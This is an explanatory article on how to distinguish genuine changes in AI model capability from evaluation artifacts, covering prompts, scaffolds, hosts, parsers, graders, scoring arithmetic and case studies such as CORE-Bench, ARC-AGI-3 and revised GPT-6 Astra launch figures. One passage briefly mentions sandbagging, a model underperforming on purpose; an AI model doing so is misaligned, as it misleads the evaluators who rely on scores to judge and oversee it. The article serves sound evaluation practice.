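# How to tell a real change in AI capability from an error in the evaluation

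## What lies between a model's ability and its reported score

A benchmark is a test for AI models with a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use the scores to choose between models. Some safety policies also require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that developers judge partly from such tests. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a poor result on a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark to a long slump in AI funding, and a 2012 result on the image benchmark ImageNet to the deep learning boom that followed.

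A score can change because the model changed or because the test did. An evaluation artifact is a change in score that comes from the test or its processing, with no matching change in capability. Capability here means what the model can do under some reasonable prompt and setup. In 2023, for example, many people concluded from one test that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. Recognising such cases requires knowing the steps that turn a model's answers into a score.

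### From one question to a headline number

A simple test item might read, "A book costs $15. Mia pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?" The answer key, the list of reference answers, contains "$5". The harness is the software that runs the test, records the outputs and computes the score. It first places the question in a prompt, which may include instructions to think step by step or to finish with a line in a set format.

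Evaluators word these prompts differently even when the items are identical. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The four use different prompt templates, and their default temperature (the setting for randomness in the output) ranges from 0 to 1. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% across prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The prompt has mattered much more in other tests. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports a test of a fine-tuned model on the same 11 cases with two prompts, marked by the same code. The model got 73% right with the product's own prompt and 0% with a generic one, because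 it then replied with actions outside the five that the marking scheme allowed. Eleven cases is a very small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from eight right answers to none.

The harness then sends the prompt to the model. Evaluators choose a limit on output length, a level of reasoning effort and often a company to host the model, and these choices can change the score. When Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some applied a lower length limit than they advertised. One host never received the reasoning setting, so three supposedly different levels of effort performed alike. If the output on Mia's change is cut off mid-reasoning, the model gets no credit for an item that it was about to answer correctly. Epoch AI also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its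 own programming interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service.

Mia's question needs no tools, but many current items do, such as fixing a bug in a large program. For these, the evaluator adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act in many steps. The scaffold passes on the model's commands, returns the results, shortens the history when it grows too long and eventually stops the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easily confused with the harness that runs the test. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, an Anthropic product.

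The effect of a scaffold varies between benchmarks, so an evaluator cannot assume that an effect measured on one will hold on another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models under three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A small share of the variance can still reflect a sizeable difference in success rates. If half of all runs have a 45% chance of success and the other half 55%, that ten-point gap accounts for just 1% of the variance in single pass-or-fail results. One of the three models did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse under one scaffold than under the other two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds. Its coefficient ranges from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing scientific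 results, with wide error margins.

Suppose the model's output on the simple item ends with "She gets 5 dollars back." The parser, the code that extracts the final answer from an output, may find no answer because it is written to search for a line beginning with "Answer:". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, reports that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

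If the parser does pick out "5 dollars", the grader compares it with the key. A grader can be a matching rule, a test program, a second model or a person. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a benchmark where the key was "$5" and the grader marked both "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. Anthropic found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…". Marking correct work wrong is called false rejection. The opposite error, false acceptance, is marking wrong, empty or cheating work right. One rule-based checker in *Checking the Checkers* accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. The key may also be wrong, and then even an accurate comparison gives a bad mark.

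The marks are then combined into a metric, and the same agent can get different scores depending on which metric is used. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

Finally, the reported score depends on which items the evaluator counts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 330 problems scores 69% if the total is 477 and 66% if it is 500.

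### Capability and behaviour

Prompt, settings and scaffold affect what a model does on a given occasion. Narayanan and Kapoor call this behaviour and distinguish it from capability, because a model may not display a capability it has in response to a particular prompt. Their argument started from how developers build chatbots. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model its capabilities, takes months for the largest models, and happens once. Developers then fine-tune the model regularly, which costs far less and can bring out a capability or suppress it. We should therefore expect a released model's behaviour to vary a good deal while its capabilities stay largely the same.

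That account of training is out of date. Developers now do extensive reinforcement learning after pre-training, which can add to what a model can do, so an update may well change capability too. The distinction still holds, and it makes success stronger evidence than failure. A model that succeeds reliably under one reasonable prompt, on items it has not seen before, has the capability, but one that fails under a single prompt may either lack the capability or have been given a poor prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists how to tell these two kinds of failure apart among the field's open questions.

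A single failed item is even weaker evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats capability the way social scientists treat intelligence or personality, as something researchers can't measure directly and must infer from many imperfect indicators. Each question is one such indicator, and confusing wording can spoil it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items.

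NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends always marking every model the same way. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Finding a prompt and setup that bring out a model's ability is called elicitation, and a comparison is hard to interpret if one model had much more of it than the other.

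A change in behaviour can still do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that users spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work for them, and that an update can break those prompts, or a product built on them, even when the model keeps every capability. A company whose software accepts five commands has a real problem when the model starts to issue a sixth. Whether a drop in a score is an artifact therefore depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. The 0% in the *Augur* test is an artifact as a measure of the model's judgment, but it correctly predicts the result for anyone who planned to use the generic prompt.

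### A simple model of marking errors

The errors of the parser and the grader lend themselves to arithmetic. Let p be the true success rate, the share of items on which the model's work is correct under the prompt and setup of the test. Let r be the false rejection rate, the share of correct work that the harness marks wrong, whether the parser or the grader is to blame. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect work that it marks right. Correct work that survives the marking contributes p(1 − r) to the score, and incorrect work that slips through contributes (1 − p)f:

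observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (observed score − f) / (1 − r − f)

Suppose a model scores 60%, and we estimate from a manual check that the harness rejects 20% of correct answers (r) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (f). Then the share of items the model answered correctly is p = (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.55 / 0.75, or about 73%. In a test of 1,000 items, the model answered about 733 correctly. The harness accepted about 587 of those and 13 of the 267 wrong answers, for a total of 600.

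Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark other models' answers. They also show that the observed score is too high when p is below f / (r + f) and too low when p is above it. With r at 20% and f at 5%, this threshold is 20%, so the harness overstates the scores of models whose p is below 20% and understates the scores of those above it.

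When two runs share the same r and f, the errors shrink a real difference between them without reversing it, as long as r and f add up to less than 1. In the example, a true gain of ten points would show up as 7.5. Trouble starts when r or f changes between the runs:

| Run | True success rate p | False rejection r | False acceptance f | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 73.3% | 20% | 5% | 60.0% |
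| Same model, repaired parser | 73.3% | 5% | 5% | 71.0% |
| Same model, laxer grader | 73.3% | 20% | 25% | 65.3% |
| Better model, more correct work rejected | 80.0% | 26% | 5% | 60.2% |

Repairing the parser adds eleven points, which a reader could easily mistake for progress by the model. In the last row, a real improvement almost disappears. Lee and colleagues also warn that some apparent advances may be evaluation artifacts.

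Rates of this size do occur. For rule-based checkers on mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* reports an average r of 7% to 14% with very little false acceptance, and on general science questions r rises to between 42% and 65%. The value of r also changes with the model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve complicated problems whose answers the rules cannot handle. These findings make the last row of the table plausible.

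Measuring r and f once and reusing them indefinitely is risky for the same reason. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the rates carry over from one model to another only if the judge errs equally often on both. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that correcting a new version of an agent with the old version's error rates can leave a larger error than no correction at all. The estimates are also noisy, and dividing by 1 − r − f magnifies the noise. For a judge with r at 10%, f at 30% and an observed score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 200 hand-marked answers, split evenly between correct and incorrect ones, to get a 95% confidence interval for p narrower than ten points, even with an unlimited number of test items. The formula gives a negative p whenever the observed score is below f, which is a sign that the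 estimates are off or the sample is too small.

Even an exact p describes only behaviour, since it is the success rate under one prompt and one setup. Two other problems can make the score a poor guide to capability even when the harness reads and marks every answer correctly. A model may have memorised test items from its training data (contamination), and so score higher than it would on new questions of the same kind. It may also underperform deliberately (sandbagging). Repairing the parser or the answer key fixes neither problem, because the cause lies in the model. Evaluators need other methods, such as using fresh or private items to guard against memorisation.

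### What benchmark papers report

Applying these checks to a published score depends on what the evaluators disclosed. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmark papers for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. They narrowed 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

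Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the differences reported in the other papers are not necessarily noise, but many papers did not provide the analysis needed for a strong claim. Exact matching, the kind of grading that marks "5 dollars" wrong, was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement. The review also does not cover tests that companies release outside the conferences.

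Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark author do an error analysis, which means going through a model's failures to see what caused them. They don't report how many benchmarks include one, but they note that GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems much like the one about Mia's change, does not.

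## Confirm that both scores were produced under the same settings

Eight settings need to match between the two scores. Comparing them is the easiest check and should come first, because it usually takes only the documentation, whereas analysing a model's errors requires obtaining and reading its outputs.

| Setting | How a mismatch can move the score |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | One name can cover several versions of a model, with different abilities |
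| Reasoning effort | A model that reasons for longer usually gets more hard items right |
| Token, turn and time limits | A run that hits a limit usually counts as a failure, even if the model was close to the answer |
| Scaffold | It controls what the model remembers between steps and how it issues commands |
| Tools | With a search engine or a code interpreter, a model can look up or compute what it would otherwise have to know |
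| API provider | The company that hosts the model may cut off outputs, return errors or ignore a setting |
| Hardware resources | On a slow machine, or one with little memory, the programs that an agent starts may time out or crash |
| Number of attempts | Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds gives a higher score than a single attempt |

The wording of the prompt is a setting too, but finding out how much it matters takes new runs of the model.

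Scores listed under the same model name may come from different versions, or even from more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document for a model released in September 2026, warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at their launch. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a medical benchmark. When Fable's provider refused a request, OpenAI used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, so the score combines results from both models. A developer can also test one version and release another. Meta denied reports that it had done so with Llama 4 in 2025, but its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some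 of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

A difference in the number of attempts is easy to overlook because one-attempt and four-attempt scores are both percentages of the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Comparing Sol's one-attempt score with Astra's four-attempt score would give a gap of 43 points, but the gap is 32 when both models get one attempt. No formula converts one kind of score into the other. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving every task, its four-attempt score would be 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96%. Its actual score was 68.7% because it failed many of the same tasks every time.

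### CORE-Bench: 42%, 78% and 95% for the same model

In late 2025, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% in about a week, though nobody had changed the model. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and must install everything the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the output. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), explains the 53-point increase.

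HAL's team built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with it. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, and got 78%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $87 for the Claude Code run and at least $153 for a run that scored 42%.

The rest of the rise came from grading. To allow for rounding and random variation, the team had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around the three results. The usual formula for three runs gives an interval of about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. When a program gave the same number every time, the standard deviation was zero and the interval shrank to a single point, so the grader marked answers wrong for differences in the last decimal places. Other questions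 had more than one valid reading. The team reviewed Opus 4.5's answers to the eight affected tasks and judged them all correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's data was no longer online.

The percentages fit a benchmark of 45 tasks, which makes it possible to split the rise:

| Step | Tasks solved | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold | 19 of 45 | 42.2% | |
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | +35.6 |
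| Correct answers regraded | 42 of 45 | 93.3% | +15.6 |
| Impossible task removed | 42 of 44 | 95.5% | +2.1 |

The scaffold accounts for two thirds of the rise and the grading for one third. (Regrading eight tasks added only seven to the total, presumably because the grader had already passed one of them.)

This split depends on the order of the steps, because the team regraded only the Claude Code run. The grader may also have rejected correct answers among the 26 failures under the old scaffold. If it rejected none, the old run's corrected score is 19 of 44, or 43%, and the new scaffold added 52 points. If it rejected seven, the corrected score is 26 of 44, or 59%, and the new scaffold added 36. Opus 4.5's 95.5% is also not comparable with other models' leaderboard scores, which nobody has corrected by hand.

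Claude Code did not help every model:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Opus 4.5 scores nine points lower than Opus 4.1 under CORE-Agent but 36 points higher under Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run, and nine points is only four tasks, so Opus 4.1's higher score under CORE-Agent than under Claude Code could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 16 tasks that Opus 4.5 gained under Claude Code. The HAL team is unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

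Using the same scaffold for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison, because no single scaffold is neutral. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for measuring how much the best models can do. It also warns that an evaluator who adjusts the scaffold to each model may end up tuning it to the test. The most informative evidence about a reported jump is a grid like the one above, with the old and new models each run under the old and new scaffolds. If the new model scores higher under both, the change in scaffold can't fully explain the jump.

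### ARC-AGI-3: what the model is allowed to remember

The same problem arose in September 2026 with a much more prominent score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra featured the model's score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that score and a second one, 62.7%.

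ARC Prize calls the two setups harnesses, but they differ mainly in the scaffold's job of managing the model's memory. In the standard setup, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. In the other, the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's programming interface preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both:

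| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup and by about three points with the adapter. This difference is partly a ceiling effect, since scores near 100% have little room to vary. Still, subtracting a typical effect wouldn't make scores from different effort levels comparable, because no single correction would work in both setups.

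In July, about five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

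Many readers nevertheless saw a comparison that mixed the two setups. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra had run with OpenAI's own software. Sol's score came from the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that its own launch coverage repeated the two scores without the caveat. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. Comparing them under OpenAI's settings is harder, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from a different, semi-private set.

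OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings that developers use in their products, since those best predict how the models will do in practice. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that the official scores use one approach for everyone, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those minimal conditions. It now publishes both results with labels.

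The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do under some reasonable setup. The adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, and the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. The standard setup is better for measuring how well models perform with the same few aids. It may still favour some models, because developers train their models to work with different kinds of memory.

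The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter for its perfect score, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Fable 5.2 scored higher on that setup, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

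### The revised launch figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it, and republished it within hours with several other numbers changed. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared archived copies. The last column below comes from a later copy of OpenAI's page.

| Score | First copy | Later that day | September 4 | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
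| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

All five ended where they started. The mathematics scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points is a difference of four problems.

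The ExploitBench row shows how much a single setting can matter to a claim of progress. In this internal version of the test, the model has to run its own code by exploiting 20 severe vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0%, which is seven times Sol's score under one setting (5.5%) and a little over three times its score under the other (11.5%). The six-point difference between Sol's two scores is about one vulnerability out of 20.

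OpenAI has given two explanations for the difference. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning effort that customers could not buy, which would make 5.5% the realistic figure. In a footnote on the later page, it calls the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using the maximum effort would not face. That would make 11.5% closer to what customers get. Both explanations may be partly true, since two settings could have changed together, but a reader still can't tell which score to compare with Astra's.

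OpenAI also revised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, from 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists before the launch to 99.9% on the published page. This revision is easier to trace because both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI apparently just switched from one row to the other. It states on its page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

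That policy raises scores slightly even when effort makes no difference, because the best of several noisy results tends to be lucky. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found standard deviations of more than 1.5 points between single runs on SWE-bench Verified. If a model's true score were the same at six effort levels and each result had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the six would on average be 1.9 points too high. A developer who compared that result with a rival's single result would overstate its own model's relative performance by the same amount on average.

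On September 22, OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a family of medical benchmarks, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, rose from 63.4% on the launch page to 64.7% in the corrected system card. Sol's score stayed at 60.5%, so Astra's lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.2. The correction is small, but it shows that a developer's staff can run their own model with the wrong settings and take weeks to notice.

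OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, saying that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing, a practice known as benchmaxxing. They also complained that the system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by last-minute changes, because the model version, the computing allowance and the grading are usually still changing in the final days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

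The archived copies don't show whether OpenAI was selecting favourable results. Most of the changes in the table made Astra look better for a while, but some other edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models, and the misconfiguration on HealthBench had lowered Astra's score. At least one reversal came only after Fortune asked about it. Scores can also drift upwards without deliberate selection, because people look harder for a mistake when their own model does worse than they expected, and so find more of the errors that lowered its score. Chen's proposal would help in either case, since a reader who knows which setting changed can judge the new number without guessing at motives.

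### Hosts and machines

Hosting companies can also introduce differences that the evaluator never chose and may not notice. Epoch AI calls bugs and instability at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors. To compare hosts, it averaged the scores from four runs of each open model on GPQA-Diamond.

Besides cut-off answers and a lost reasoning setting, it found hosts that rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Several hosts set a length limit that was too low for GPQA-Diamond, where the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word). A few requests ran past the ten-minute limit. Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it reached the length limit.

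Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a share e of requests fails for reasons unrelated to the question, the observed score is the true success rate times (1 − e). With a true rate of 75% and 8% of requests failing, the score is 0.75 × 0.92, or 69%. A reader who saw 75% from one host and 69% from another could easily conclude that the second host had damaged the model.

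Dropping failed requests from the total only partly fixes the problem. It works if the failures are random, but hard questions tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to hit a limit. Excluding those questions would make the test easier and the score too high. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score. Its experiment therefore shows how much a host can distort the score when an evaluation is careless, and overstates the effect on careful evaluations.

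The hosts did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this fits a general pattern in which new releases come with bugs that the hosts fix over time. A model may therefore score higher a month after launch even though it hasn't changed, and launch week is when most people want to know how good it is. The developer's own service is a useful reference, but evaluators with private test questions may prefer not to send them there because it often offers weaker data protection than other hosts.

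The machine an agent works on can also affect its score. An agent that fixes software may have to install packages, compile a program and run its tests. If the evaluator allows little memory, the operating system may stop the program halfway, and the agent fails with commands that would have worked with more memory. A slow processor can also make the agent fail if there is a time limit. Epoch AI considers the environment less important than the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. The effect must also depend on how close the agent comes to the limits. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit of ExploitGym, another security benchmark, for both Astra and Sol, and reports that this made little difference because both models work quickly.

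Before attributing a lower score to the model, an evaluator should check the log of failed runs, count how many ended in a crash, a timeout or a rejected request, and rerun those under a higher limit. If they succeed, the original limit contributed to the lower score.

### When the service really got worse

Mismatched settings are a common explanation for a surprising score, but sometimes the model has gotten worse. In August and September 2025, users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving poorer answers, and Anthropic confirmed that bugs had degraded them.

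Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, collected Anthropic's notices about the incident. Faults in the software that serves the models had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A separate bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with more impact from August 29. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12. The company declared the incident resolved on September 17 and published a technical postmortem.

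These were serving bugs, so the models had probably not lost any capability. Users still got worse answers without changing anything themselves. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 in July and again on September 1, with the same snapshot and settings, could have measured a real decline in the service.

An ordinary benchmark might well have missed it. Suppose that a bug spoils 1% of requests. On a test with one request per question, the score falls by at most one point, while Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. But if the bug occurs at random, a programmer whose agent makes 50 requests in a session has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting at least one bad response. A steady benchmark score therefore does not refute complaints from people who use a model for long tasks.

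Anyone checking such complaints should look at the developer's incident page for the dates in question, then run the same snapshot through a second host on the same day. If the two hosts give clearly different results under the same settings, one of them is probably serving the model incorrectly.

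## Check that the answers were read correctly

If both runs used the same settings, the next step is to check whether the parser found a final answer in each output. The parse rate is the share of outputs in which it did. When a model starts to present its answers differently, the parse rate can rise or fall sharply, and the score moves with it even if the model solves the same problems.

### How parsers find an answer

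Most parsers search the output for a list of patterns in a fixed order. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses four: a number after "####", a number inside the LaTeX command \boxed, a number after "the answer is" and, otherwise, the last number in the text. Fewer than 0.1% of outputs matched none of these patterns. The last rule keeps that figure low, but it can pick the wrong number. If a model wrote "Mia gets $5 back from her $20", the parser would extract 20 instead of 5. A high parse rate therefore doesn't prove that the parser read the answers correctly.

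The patterns used to extract answers can also be too narrow. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, *ABCD* (2026) found that the main pattern matched over 95% of outputs for most models but only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models, largely because of details such as missing spaces. Parsers can also misread numbers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, which uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma to mark decimals. Their parser turned 114.200 into 114.2 and would have turned 3,5 into 35. The first error caused only five of the model's 1,100 answers to be wrongly marked incorrect, but tests in English would not have revealed it.

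Many evaluators ask for the answer in a box or on its own line, which makes it easier to parse. The score then also depends on whether the model follows that format. On MATH, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* found that most extraction failures came from missing boxes and few from formulas the parser could not interpret.

For multiple-choice questions, a harness can compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next word instead of reading the text it writes. This always produces an answer. But Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that a model can earn credit for giving the right letter a higher probability than the other three, even when it would have written a different word. Developers of closed models also don't always disclose these probabilities.

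A second language model can read the output and copy out the answer, and it handles unexpected wording better. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), models used this way agreed with human checkers on 95% to 99% of outputs, depending on the task. An audit of 100 outputs in *LogicSkills* (2026) found one clear error, in which the extractor missed that the tested model had changed its answer midway. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses patterns for multiple-choice questions and a model for open answers, according to its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

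The choice of parser can matter more than most differences between models. Zheng and Hsu (*Grading the Grader*, 2026) gave 153 numerical tasks to LAMBDA, a data-analysis system made of language-model agents. A human reviewer judged 72 of its answers (47%) correct. A parser that took the last number in the output recognised only 19 of these, for a score of 12%. A parser that searched near words from the question raised the score to 41% (62 answers), and a language model with a slightly looser tolerance for rounding raised it to 46% (70 answers). None of the three methods accepted a wrong answer, so the scores differed only in how many correct answers each method missed.

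### How a change of style becomes a change of score

Let q be the parse rate, a the accuracy among parsed outputs, and c the average credit for an unparsed output. Then

score = q × a + (1 − q) × c

Most harnesses count an unparsed output as wrong, so c is zero. *ABCD* instead substitutes a random answer, which makes c about 10% on questions with ten options. *SLMJury* (2026) excludes unparsed outputs, so the score equals a. With a parse rate of 80% and an accuracy of 90% among parsed outputs, the same run scores 72%, 74% or 90% under these three conventions, respectively.

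A paper from November 2026 shows how large the effect can be. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages with reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH rose from 48.7% to 84.8%, averaged over seven subject areas. They then checked how often the model had put its answer in a box, and how often it got credit with and without one:

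| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box (q) | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy with a box (a) | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Credit without a box (c) | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| Score over all 5,000 problems | 51.0% | 85.8% |

The formula gives the scores in the last row. The score is 0.552 × 0.911 + 0.448 × 0.015 = 0.510 before training and 0.916 × 0.926 + 0.084 × 0.114 = 0.858 afterwards, a gain of almost 35 points. Boxing more answers accounts for (0.916 − 0.552) × 0.911, or about 33 of those points. Higher accuracy among boxed answers adds 1.4 points, and the change in credit for unboxed answers adds 0.3.

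The model may have learned more than to box its answers. The split assumes that 91% of the answers that gained a box would have been right before training. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, and they warn that the split doesn't show those answers were correct. The model may have left out the box mainly when it was stuck, in which case more boxes could mean more solved problems.

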